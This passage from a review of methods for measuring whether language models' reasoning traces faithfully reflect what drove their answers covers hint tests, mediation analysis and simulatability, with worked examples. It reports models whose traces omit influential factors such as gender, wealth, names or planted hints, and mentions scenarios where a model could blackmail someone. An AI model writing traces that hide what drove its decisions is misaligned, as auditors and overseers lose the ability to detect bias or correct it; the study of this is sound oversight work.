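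A follow-up study of 75 models suggests that penalising such indiscriminate mentions matters more than using exact probabilities. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, recalculated the correlation after replacing each shift with a record of whether the answer changed. This simpler version accounted for 92% of the variation in the original correlation, while the old yes-or-no score accounted for 9%. The simpler version also works for commercial models whose probabilities are not available.

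Correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how many of the insertions change the answer. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the words that change an answer and 10% of those that don't. By the formula in the follow-up study, the correlation is 0.70 if half of the words change the answer but only 0.23 if one in a hundred does, even though the explanations are equally informative in both cases. When few insertions matter, correlation favours short explanations, because they contain fewer irrelevant words.

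To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues asked models for explanations of different lengths and compared how often the explanations mentioned words that affected the answer with how often they mentioned words that did not. The score runs from 0.5, when a mention carries no information about whether a word mattered, to 1. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. The researchers caution that they used ordinary common-sense tasks, where a model has little reason to hide how it reached its answer.

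*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, from September 2026, extends the approach to eight models that answer questions about photographs. For this study (2026), the researchers used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. The table gives the averages on two datasets:

| When the model wrote the explanation | Yes-or-no score | Correlation |
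|---|---|---|
| Before the answer, as a trace | 0.93 and 0.90 | 0.20 and 0.13 |
| After the answer | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.30 and 0.26 |

The yes-or-no scores are high mainly because removing one object seldom changed the answer, and this version counts every unchanged answer as a pass. The correlations are much lower, and explanations that came too late to affect the answer score better on them.

Part of the difference may come from the editing. The researchers checked this on one model by putting 500 images through the editor without removing anything. When the model wrote a trace first, editing alone shifted its answers by 0.079 on average, more than half of the 0.138 shift from removing an object. When it answered first, editing alone shifted its answers by 0.035, compared with 0.096 for removing an object. Shifts unrelated to the object would weaken both correlations, probably the one for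 traces more.

### Comparing each factor's effect with its mentions

There is little reason to expect an explanation to mention a random adjective. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead tested facts already in the question. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked which of two candidates was better for a nursing job. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills, but never gender.

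Their method uses a second language model to list the facts in a question and rewrite the question with one fact changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version, each with a trace. They then estimate two numbers for every fact:

- Effect: how much the probabilities of the answers change when the fact changes. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ Q(x) log[Q(x)/P(x)], where P and Q are the probabilities before and after the change, averaged over the alternative versions.
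- Mentions: the share of explanations, across all versions of the question, that imply the fact influenced the answer.

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across its facts. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping at a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements while the rich man double-checked the oven. The model had to say who was generally incompetent, with "Undetermined" as one of the options.

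| Fact | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentions | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they were helping with | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o scored −0.34. It almost always chose "Undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man asking for help. That information had apparently made the model cautious about stereotypes, but its explanations did not mention this caution.

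GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, although it almost never mentioned wealth, the second-largest influence on its answer. Swapping which man was rich more than doubled its probability of choosing the one asking for help. A good average score can therefore hide the omission an auditor most needs to find. Matton and colleagues recommend reporting both a model's score and which facts it leaves out.

In a medical exam question about a 19-year-old who had collapsed, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. Faithfulness scores for single questions are imprecise because most questions contain few facts, and Claude's score for this one was −0.27, with a 90% interval from −0.75 to 0.22. An auditor can still use the individual effects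 to decide where to look.

The mention figures are averages over many traces, so they describe a model's general tendencies but do not show the weight of each fact in a particular trace.

### Is an omission unfaithful or only incomplete?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. They argue that any trace has to leave out most of the model's computation, and that a trace that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the process accurately. In their view, omitting the hint does not prove that a trace is unfaithful, though they do not claim that all traces are faithful.

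Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's debts and postcode, and the trace mentions only the debts. The trace is incomplete, but the reason it gives is true. If the debts had made no difference, that reason would be false. A test that checked only whether the trace mentioned the postcode would fail it in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would also have to change the debts and see whether the decision changed.

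Even so, the applicant couldn't learn from either trace that the postcode mattered. Under Barez and colleagues' completeness requirement, leaving out a factor that changed the decision is a failure of faithfulness. Whether or not we call it that, an auditor looking for discrimination couldn't learn about the postcode from the traces either. Zaman and Srivastava give a good reason not to dismiss a whole trace because of one omission, but the omission can still do harm.

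They also found that a hint can change the reasoning in a trace without being mentioned there. In one case, the model reinterpreted an electrical path as a physical path that must stay clear of obstructions. Part of a hint's effect on the answer can therefore come through the stated reasoning. A careful reader might notice that the argument is strained, but could not tell that a hint had prompted it.

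### Drawing more than one trace

To test whether omissions reflect incompleteness, Zaman and Srivastava had models write 128 traces for each question. They reasoned that if a trace leaves out the hint because it has to be selective, another trace might include it. If n traces lead to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces mentions it is

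1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if 10 out of 100 traces mention the hint, the chance is 10% with one trace and 84% with 16.

For the hint about a Stanford professor, the chance with 16 traces was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B and below 0.5 for two small Llama models. Extra traces hardly raised the chance for two other kinds of hint, in which data attached to the question gave the answer or black squares marked it. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3 32B, for which extra traces raised the chance with all three kinds.

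Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many traces probably leave out the professor because they are incomplete. They consider the objection that they picked out a few lucky traces, and reply that luck would make the curves rise similarly for every kind of hint. But this doesn't follow if the starting rates are very different.

The counts show such a difference. When Gemma wrote one trace per question, the trace mentioned the professor in 18% of the cases where that hint changed the answer. It mentioned the hint in the attached data in 0.5% of the cases where that hint changed the answer. If every trace had the same independent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention the professor 96% of the time and the attached data 8% of the time. Luck alone could therefore produce one steep curve and one nearly flat one.

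Errors by the judge may also have raised the scores. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly found an acknowledgement in 11% of the traces that had none, and drawing 16 traces gives it 16 chances to make that mistake. Such errors can't have been equally common for every curve, or the nearly flat ones would have risen too.

The experiment also increased the number of traces, not their length, so it cannot show that models omit hints for lack of space. Other evidence counts against that explanation. Chen and colleagues found that traces omitting the hint tended to be longer, and Young found no consistent relationship between the length of a model's traces and how often it disclosed the hint.

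The result shows that a model can sometimes report an influence that most of its traces leave out. But an auditor usually sees only the one trace written when the model made the decision, so for Gemma and the professor hint, the relevant figure would be about 18%, not 90%.

An auditor who can run the model again could still use extra traces to find leads. If one trace in 16 mentions the applicant's postcode, the auditor has a reason to change the postcode and see whether the decision changes. The mention alone would not show that the postcode affected the original decision, and the postcode could have affected it even if no trace mentioned it.

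## What fraction of an effect passes through the trace

A hint can change an answer directly or by changing the reasoning in the trace, even if the trace never mentions the hint. Researchers measure these two effects separately with mediation analysis, a statistical method from fields such as medicine and psychology. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* credits a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland with clarifying the method's aims.

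### Direct and indirect effects

The method compares two versions of a prompt, such as a plain question and the same question with a hint. The model writes a trace for each, and the researcher then runs the model on all four combinations of prompt and trace. Two of these would not normally occur, because they pair one prompt with the trace written for the other. A "hinted trace" is any trace the model wrote after reading the hint, whether or not it mentions the hint.

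Let Y(p, t) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer with prompt p and trace t, where 0 means plain and 1 means hinted.

- Total effect: TE = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). This is the difference the hint makes when the model writes its own trace each time.
- Natural direct effect: NDE = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). This is the difference the hint makes when the model keeps the trace it wrote without the hint.
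- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). This is the difference the hinted trace makes when the prompt itself contains no hint.

In studies of people, estimating natural effects requires assumptions that are hard to check, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. Researchers can't give a patient a drug while keeping the patient's blood pressure at what it would have been without the drug. With a language model, they can do the equivalent by changing the prompt and pasting in the trace the model wrote for the original prompt.

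Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the hinted one with these probabilities:

| | Plain trace | Hinted trace |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Hinted prompt | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The total effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The direct effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. These add up to 0.65, and the remaining 0.15 is interaction, which appears only when the hint and the hinted trace are both present. For example, the trace might conclude that the two answers are hard to tell apart. That would have little effect by itself, but it could lead the model to trust a professor's opinion if the prompt contained one.

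### Three fractions from the same four numbers

The mediation fraction is the share of the total effect that passes through the trace. Its value depends on what we do with the interaction:

| Formula | Result | Treatment of the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| NIE / TE | 0.35 / 0.80 = 44% | Counts against the trace |
| NIE / (NIE + NDE) | 0.35 / 0.65 = 54% | Left out |
| (TE − NDE) / TE | 0.50 / 0.80 = 63% | Credited to the trace |

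All of these are valid. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) gives two exact ways to split a total effect. In this example, one gives 0.30 for the direct route and 0.50 for the indirect route, and the other gives 0.45 and 0.35. Both add up to 0.80 because each split assigns the whole interaction to one of the routes.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) uses the third formula to study AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. It changes one action, keeps all later actions as they were, and subtracts the resulting direct effect from the total effect. On an artificial chain of actions whose true mediated share was one half, the method correctly gave 0.25 / 0.5. An earlier version of the paper used a different check, which showed that the mediated effect almost exactly equalled the total effect minus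 the direct effect. The new version drops this check because the software calculates the mediated effect by that subtraction, so the check could not have failed.

A yes-or-no test of whether the trace changes the model's usual answer hides the interaction between prompt and trace. With the plain prompt, swapping in the hinted trace raises the probability of the hinted answer from 0.10 to 0.45, so the model still usually gives the other answer. With the hinted prompt, the same swap raises it from 0.40 to 0.90, so the hinted answer becomes the usual one. Two researchers could therefore test the same two traces on the same model, and the one using the plain prompt could report that the trace made no difference while the one using the hinted prompt reported that it was decisive.

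For an audit, the swap under the hinted prompt seems more relevant, because the model had that prompt when it made its decision. This swap tests how close the trace was to being necessary, while the swap under the plain prompt tests how close it was to being sufficient. An auditor who wants a single fraction for a past decision should therefore prefer the third formula and state that they used it, since the choice of formula changes the result by almost 20 percentage points here.

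Chatton and colleagues stress that the values a mediation analysis compares must be possible for everyone it covers, a requirement that statisticians call positivity. Their example examines how childhood exposure to violence affects violence between dating students, and what part religious involvement plays. In 13 subgroups of the exposed students, 2% or fewer were highly religious, so the data provide little evidence about what high involvement would do in those subgroups.

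A similar problem arises when a trace discusses a professor's suggestion but the prompt mentions no professor. If the researcher pastes the trace in anyway, the model may react to the puzzling reference as well as to the reasoning. Keeping only traces that don't mention the hint avoids this, but the result then applies only to those traces.

### When the fraction misleads

The mediation fraction can be negative or exceed 100% when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Suppose a professor's hint raises the probability of an answer from 0.10 to 0.55 when the trace stays the same. The trace that the model writes after reading the hint, however, contains reasons against that answer, and lowers its probability from 0.10 to 0.05 under the plain prompt. With both the hint and the new trace, the probability is 0.50. The total effect is 0.40 and the indirect effect is −0.05, so the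 mediation fraction is −12.5%, and the direct effect accounts for 112.5%. If the trace favoured the answer and the hint itself lowered its probability, the mediation fraction could exceed 100%.

Opposing effects can also cancel. A lender's model might be biased against applicants from one district but write traces that offset the bias. Changing the district would then have no total effect, and the fraction would be undefined, even if each route had a large effect. *manymome* describes a software package for mediation analysis that calculates the fraction only when all the effects have the same sign.

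When the total effect is small, random error can produce almost any fraction. Suppose the true total effect of a hint is 0.02 and the indirect effect is 0.01, so the true fraction is 50%. If a researcher runs the model 100 times on each combination and counts the answers, the standard error of the total effect is about 0.04, twice the effect. The estimated total could easily be zero or negative. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* reports simulations in which the fraction took implausible values when there was no true total effect.

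*Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* estimates how much of the effect of environmental exposures on six measures of liver health passes through one intermediate variable. The highest estimate was 38.1%, for a liver enzyme, but its 95% interval ran from −65.6% to 77.1%. The total effect was −0.0019 and the indirect effect was −0.0033. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives 174%. The published figure differs because it summarises thousands of separately calculated ratios, and a few extreme ratios can shift such a summary a long way.

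*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, found that over a third of them reported the fraction. It cites a simulation study in which the fraction was unstable in samples of fewer than 500 participants, yet 21 of the reviewed papers had estimated it from smaller samples. The review adds that the fraction can be large even when the underlying effects are too small to matter. *LiMA*, which presents a method for genetic data, recommends considering the direct and indirect effects separately as well. For language models, researchers can publish all four probabilities so that readers can calculate whichever fraction they need.

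### The first measurements

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied mediation analysis to the reasoning traces of 12 older models. They changed the question instead of adding a hint, for example replacing "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" with "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?" GPT-4 wrote the altered questions, the researchers discarded poor ones, and the model under test wrote a trace for each version.

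The indirect effect was the drop in accuracy when the model was given the original question with the trace for the altered question. The direct effect was the drop when it was given the altered question with the original trace. The table shows both effects in percentage points for two OpenAI models, along with the share calculated using the second formula above.

| Model | Task | Indirect | Direct | Indirect share |
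|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 40.0 | 22.2 | 64% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 21.0 | 30.0 | 41% |
| GPT-4 | Causal understanding | 29.1 | 48.0 | 38% |
| ChatGPT | StrategyQA | 15.3 | 9.1 | 63% |
| ChatGPT | GSM8K | 56.3 | 1.0 | 98% |
| ChatGPT | Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 44% |

The shares omit the interaction because Paul and colleagues did not report a total effect. If changing both the question and the trace lowered GPT-4's accuracy on StrategyQA by 62.2 points, there would be no interaction, and all three formulas would give 64%. If it lowered accuracy by 80 points, the first formula would give 50% and the third 72%.

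The shares also don't measure how large the effects were. GPT-4 and ChatGPT have almost the same share on StrategyQA, but both of GPT-4's effects were more than twice as large. Two smaller models had more extreme results. On the causal task, Stable Vicuna 13B had an indirect effect of 0.6 points and a direct effect of 0.1, which gives a share of 86% even though the trace hardly affected the answer. Llama 2 7B Chat had an indirect effect of −2.3 and a direct effect of 8.6, which gives a share of −37%.

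A low share doesn't show that a model hides its reasoning, either. On the word problems, GPT-4 often recognised that the swapped-in steps were wrong and then wrote correct ones. This lowered its indirect effect, just as open corrections lower the score in tests that plant a mistake.

The result also seems to depend on which model wrote the trace. Paul and colleagues tested ChatGPT a second time with traces written by GPT-4. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's indirect effect fell from 15.3 to 2.6 and its direct effect rose from 9.1 to 13.6, so the indirect share fell from 63% to 16%. On the word problems, the share fell from 98% to 78%.

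One possible reason is that models make less use of text they would not have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Thought Branches*, using fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns, into the model's traces. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model's traces had little effect on its decisions. When the researchers sampled sentences with a similar meaning from the model itself, at that point in its trace, the effects were much larger, and some sentences eliminated the blackmail entirely. A mediation study of one model should therefore use that model's own traces.

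Paul and colleagues also found that the indirect effect tended to shrink on longer word problems. For ChatGPT, it was 65.6 points on two-step problems and 21 on six-step problems. The decline may partly reflect lower starting accuracy, since models probably got fewer of the longer problems right to begin with, and accuracy can't fall by more than its starting level. The result therefore may not contradict the finding that answers depend more on the trace when tasks are hard.

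### Traces that carry a hint without mentioning it

Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies mediation analysis to traces that fail the hint test because they don't mention the hint. If such a trace only justified an answer that the hint had already settled, pasting it under the plain prompt should not affect the answer.

When the hint was a Stanford professor's suggestion, its indirect effect through the trace on the hinted answer's probability was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma 3 4B on two sets of science questions, but the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on one of those sets and on StrategyQA.

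Which effect dominated also depended on the kind of hint. It was usually the direct effect when data attached to the question gave the answer, and the indirect effect when black squares marked the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that attached data reveal the answer outright, which encourages the model to justify it afterwards, while the squares are subtle enough that the model works towards the answer in its trace. The small models' traces almost never mentioned either hint, so the hint test gives nearly the same result for both despite this difference.

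They also used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate states into the words the model would be most likely to produce if it had to produce a word at that point. Words related to the hint, such as "professor", did not appear in the traces but ranked among the top five in several kinds of places, including near the word "answer", around "however" and at the start of numbered steps. This fits the idea that the hint influenced the reasoning as the model wrote it, but the mediation results are stronger evidence because they come from interventions.

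They also report that traces can work by making the other options less likely, as well as by making the hinted one more likely, but this conclusion is less secure. If a model had to choose one of the listed options, the two effects would be the same, since the probabilities would add up to 1. They can differ only because the model also gives some probability to text that isn't one of the options.

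In tests of larger models, Llama 3.3 70B showed indirect effects for the professor hint too. But Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, had a negative indirect effect on both sets of questions when attached data gave the answer, so the traces it wrote after seeing the data made the hinted answer less likely. The mediation fraction in such a case could be negative, even though the trace clearly influences the answer.

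Errors in detecting mentions could have undermined these findings. In a check against human labels, the judge model identified only 31% of the traces that acknowledged the hint, so some traces classed as silent may have mentioned it. The mediation tests seem to avoid most of this problem because they used only traces without any hint-related words. Zaman and Srivastava dropped Qwen3 32B from one test because it had produced no such traces.

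### Where in the trace the influence appears

An indirect effect does not prove that the reasoning led to the answer. Suppose a hint settles the answer at once, and the model then writes a justification that ends with "so the answer is C". Pasting this trace under the prompt without the hint would probably make the model answer C, because it could copy the last line. The indirect effect would be large even though the rest of the trace was a post-hoc rationalisation.

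Cutting the trace at different points helps separate these cases. Macar and colleagues did this with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 40 exam questions for which a professor's hint raised the probability of a wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it after every sentence, placed each partial trace after the prompt without the hint, and had the model continue each one 100 times.

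The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the pasted part got longer. If the model had only copied a final statement, the share would have jumped at the end. Macar and colleagues call this gradual effect "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the hint. An auditor checking one sentence at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them, because no single sentence accounts for most of the effect.

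The experiment doesn't show how much of the rise came from the hint. All 40 traces ended in the hinted answer, and the model sometimes gives that answer without a hint. Pasting in a trace from one of those unhinted runs would presumably also make the model more likely to give that answer. Comparing the effects of the two kinds of trace would show how much the hint added.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used the same method and model on medical questions. They added either a false clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare statement that that option was correct. They studied 40 traces that reached the wrong option without mentioning the addition, 20 for each type.

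| What the researchers added | Point in the trace where the wrong answer reached 50% | Average probability of the wrong answer over the trace |
|---|---|---|
| False clinical claim | 35% | 0.56 |
| Bare statement of the answer | 72% | 0.24 |

These medians suggest that false evidence affects the reasoning early, while a bare statement acts closer to the conclusion. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that they had no comparison with ordinary traces, so part of the late rise may only reflect when models normally commit to an answer. The traces they studied were also unusual because they didn't mention the addition, which was true of only 2% to 19% of traces across the models tested.

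Macar and colleagues also studied a decision closer to a loan application. Qwen3 8B had to say whether a job applicant should get an interview. The résumé stayed the same, but the name varied to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They collected 500 traces for each version, grouped similar sentences, and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind of sentence. It fell sharply, for instance, after sentences calling the candidate overqualified. The name affected which sentences the model tended to write, and these shifts helped explain the differences in its decisions.

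Even a mediation fraction of 100% would not make a trace a good explanation, because traces almost never mention such biases. For example, the name could affect the answer entirely through the trace's remarks about experience and seniority.

### Measuring dependence as information

Mediation analysis needs a hint or some other change to the prompt, and each result concerns only that change. Jia and colleagues developed measures in May 2026 that work on an ordinary prompt and trace. They write P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, and set three requirements:

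- Sufficiency: the trace contains enough information to determine the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once we know the trace, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a decision with two outcomes, it ranges from 0 bits when the outcome is certain to 1 bit when both are equally likely. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. "Sufficiency" here describes what the text contains and does not imply that the text caused the answer.

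Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by having a separate model read the trace and calculating the entropy of its prediction, which is how uncertain it is about the answer. If that model gives a refusal a probability of 99%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. A trace that ends by stating the answer would do very well on this measure, whatever came before.

For the other two requirements, they block parts of the text while the model computes its answer, a technique called masking. They compare the resulting probabilities with the original ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which Matton and colleagues also used:

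KL-DE = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL-Nec = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

KL-DE measures how much the answer's probabilities change when a researcher blocks the answer's direct access to the prompt, and KL-Nec measures how much they change when the researcher blocks its access to the trace. Suppose a lender's model normally has a 90% probability of refusing an application. The probability falls to 60% when the researcher blocks direct access to the application, and to 85% when the researcher blocks the trace. Then KL-DE is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23, and KL-Nec is 0.01. By these measures, the decision relied much more on the application than on the trace.

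Another pair of measures uses gradients, which show how sensitive the model's score for its answer is to a tiny change in its numerical representation of each piece of text. Jia and colleagues add up these sensitivities. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total, and Grad-Nec is the trace's share. If the sensitivities add up to 3 for the prompt, 6 for the trace and 1 for the answer's own text, Grad-DE is 30% and Grad-Nec is 60%.

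A validation test of the measures compared two models on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged whether the traces acknowledged the hint's influence. The acknowledgement rate was 89.4% for Qwen3 8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3 as more faithful. KL-Nec ranked the DeepSeek model as more faithful, because blocking the trace changed Qwen3's answers less.

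Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and should not be used alone to rank models. But they compared it with a ranking based on disclosure, whereas KL-Nec measures dependence on the trace, so both rankings may be right. Blocking the trace leaves the hint in the prompt, so a model that openly acknowledges the hint can still follow it and give the same answer without the trace.

Ranking two models correctly is also weak support for the measures that passed, since a measure unrelated to faithfulness would do so half the time. The gradient measures could reflect trace length as well, because they add up sensitivity over all the text. If every word were equally influential, a longer trace would receive a larger share.

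KL-DE has a separate fault. Jia and colleagues found that once a model was nearly certain of its answers, KL-DE varied strongly with the small uncertainty that remained. The formula shows why this can happen. If blocking the prompt lowers an answer's probability from 50% to 49.1%, KL-DE is 0.00016. A fall from 99.9% to 99%, also 0.9 percentage points, gives 0.0067, about 40 times as much. Grad-DE varied more smoothly, so Jia and colleagues treat the gradient measures as their main ones.

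### Dependence that the stated logic does not support

All of these measures treat the trace as a single block. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) examines how the steps in a trace depend on one another. A trace presents some steps as following from others, but the model may not rely on them that way.

Their method begins with a language model that reads the trace and works out, for every step and for the answer, a smallest set of earlier steps that would justify it, given the problem. They call this set its semantic support. They then split the information that the model takes from earlier steps into two parts:

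D₂ = Σ I(step; its support | problem)

D₁ = Σ I(step; other earlier steps | problem and support)

The sums include the final answer as a last step. D₂ is the dependence that the stated logic supports, and D₁ is the dependence beyond that. The unfaithfulness score is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

Suppose a model's trace for a loan application states that the applicant's debts are 45% of income, that the applicant lives in Northfield, and that the lender's limit is 40%. The model then refuses the loan. Only the two statements about debt justify the refusal. Suppose also that the probability of refusal is 50% given the application alone, 80% given the statements about debt as well, and 95% given the whole trace. For a single decision, Liu and colleagues measure each change by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.19 for the change from 50% to 80% and 0.09 for the change from 80% to 95%. The answer's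 score is the second divergence as a share of the total. By this measure, about 33% of the answer's dependence on the trace comes from the statement about Northfield.

To test the score, they gave models secret help and told them not to mention it. They supplied either the final answer, attributed to an expert, or an outline of the intermediate goals. These are the average scores for a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters:

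| Questions | Score for | Original prompt | Answer supplied | Outline supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| MATH | Whole trace | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.9% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole trace | 19.7% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole trace | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

The first two sets contain mathematics problems, and the third contains questions that require combining several facts. As Liu and colleagues predicted, supplying the answer raised the score for the answer, while supplying an outline raised the score for the whole trace. The method can therefore show roughly where hidden help entered, which a single mediation fraction cannot do.

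The score depends on the language model that maps the trace's logic. Liu and colleagues compared three such models on the same traces. The maps agreed closely, and the average score for whole traces varied only from 19.2% to 20.9%. All three models could still misread an argument in the same way. But identifying the logic a trace presents should be easier than guessing which steps actually influenced the answer, which both people and models do badly.

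Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the score and whether the answer was correct. The score for the answer did rise with the model's uncertainty about that answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and tasks. Part of this correlation may be built into the measure, because when a model is almost certain of its answer whatever it reads, the other steps can do little to change it.

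They also trained models to rely more on the steps that their traces present as support, with small gains. A smaller Qwen3 model averaged 17.3% on the MATH problems before training. It averaged 19.8% after ordinary training on correct solutions, 19.7% after training with their faithfulness method, and 18.3% when they combined that method with removing steps that did not lead to the answer.

The score omits the direct route from prompt to answer, because D₁ and D₂ both take the problem as given and measure only the information the model gets from its own earlier steps. This explains how the score could be as low as 5.0% on the MATH problems when the prompt contained the answer. The model could have taken the answer straight from the prompt, yet 95% of the answer's dependence on the trace still counted as faithful. If the model had ignored its trace, D₁ and D₂ would both be 0 and the score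 would be undefined. An auditor would also need to measure the direct effect, because the answer may barely depend on the trace even when the score is low.

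## Whether the trace helps an observer predict the model

Even when most of a prompt's effect on the answer passes through the trace, a reader may learn little from the trace about how the model decides. Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps an observer, either a person or another language model, predict the model's answers.

### Same input or changed input

In the simpler form of the test, the observer sees an input and an explanation, and predicts the answer the model gave to that input. In the other form, which researchers call counterfactual simulatability, the observer also sees the answer, and predicts what the model will answer when the input changes. For example, if a lender's model refuses a loan and its stated reason is that the applicant's debts exceed 40% of income, an observer might predict that it would approve the same applicant with debts of 30%. The researcher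 then runs the model on the changed application to check the prediction.

Observers can often guess right without an explanation, so the usual measure is a difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If an explanation raises the accuracy of an observer's predictions from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 percentage points. Some researchers divide this by the room for improvement, here 30 points, to get a normalised gain of 33%. A normalised gain of 100% means the predictions became perfect, and a negative one means the explanations made them less accurate.

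### Explanations that give away the answer

When the input stays the same, an explanation can score well just by stating the answer. Anyone who reads "so I refuse the loan" can predict the refusal, whatever else the explanation contains. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. They don't consider it a fault in itself, since they estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time on one set of questions and 97% on another. But they wanted to know what an explanation adds beyond the answer, so they proposed a correction:

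1. Train a small language model, the simulator, to predict the answers of the model under test from the input, the explanation or both.
2. Count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone.
3. Calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations.
4. Average the two gains, giving both groups equal weight whatever their size.

Suppose a simulator predicts 100 loan decisions, with these results:

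| Explanations | Cases | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 63 (70%) | 90 (100%) | 30 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 (60%) | 4 (40%) | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 69 (69%) | 94 (94%) | 25 points |

The uncorrected gain is 25 points, but the corrected one is (30 − 20)/2 = 5 points.

On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator predicted 93.7% of one model's answers when given that model's explanations. The corrected score was −15.8 points, because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the simulator. Human explanations had a corrected score of 4.3 points on the same task.

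However, equal weighting gives rare cases a lot of influence. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score. That 3% is also an unfavourable sample. The simulator can fail on an explanation alone because the explanation suggests either no answer or a wrong one, so a poor result for this group is partly built into the method.

Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations. The ratings did not correlate with the corrected score, but they were higher for explanations that leaked the answer. People seem to prefer explanations that tell them the answer, which is another reason not to use their ratings to measure faithfulness.

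### Predicting answers to changed inputs

Changing the input reduces leakage, because the observer is no longer predicting the original answer. When researchers tested GPT-4 in 2023, it answered that a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, was hard to get in Casablanca. Its explanation was that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly was hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked, it answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

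The example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers. Language models then wrote ten related questions for each explanation, and paid annotators judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each new question. The precision of an explanation is the share of these implied answers that match the model's actual answers.

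For GPT-4, precision was 81.1% when it explained before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterwards. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 77.3% and 76.8%. To check the method, the researchers forced a model to defend the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Precision was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations.

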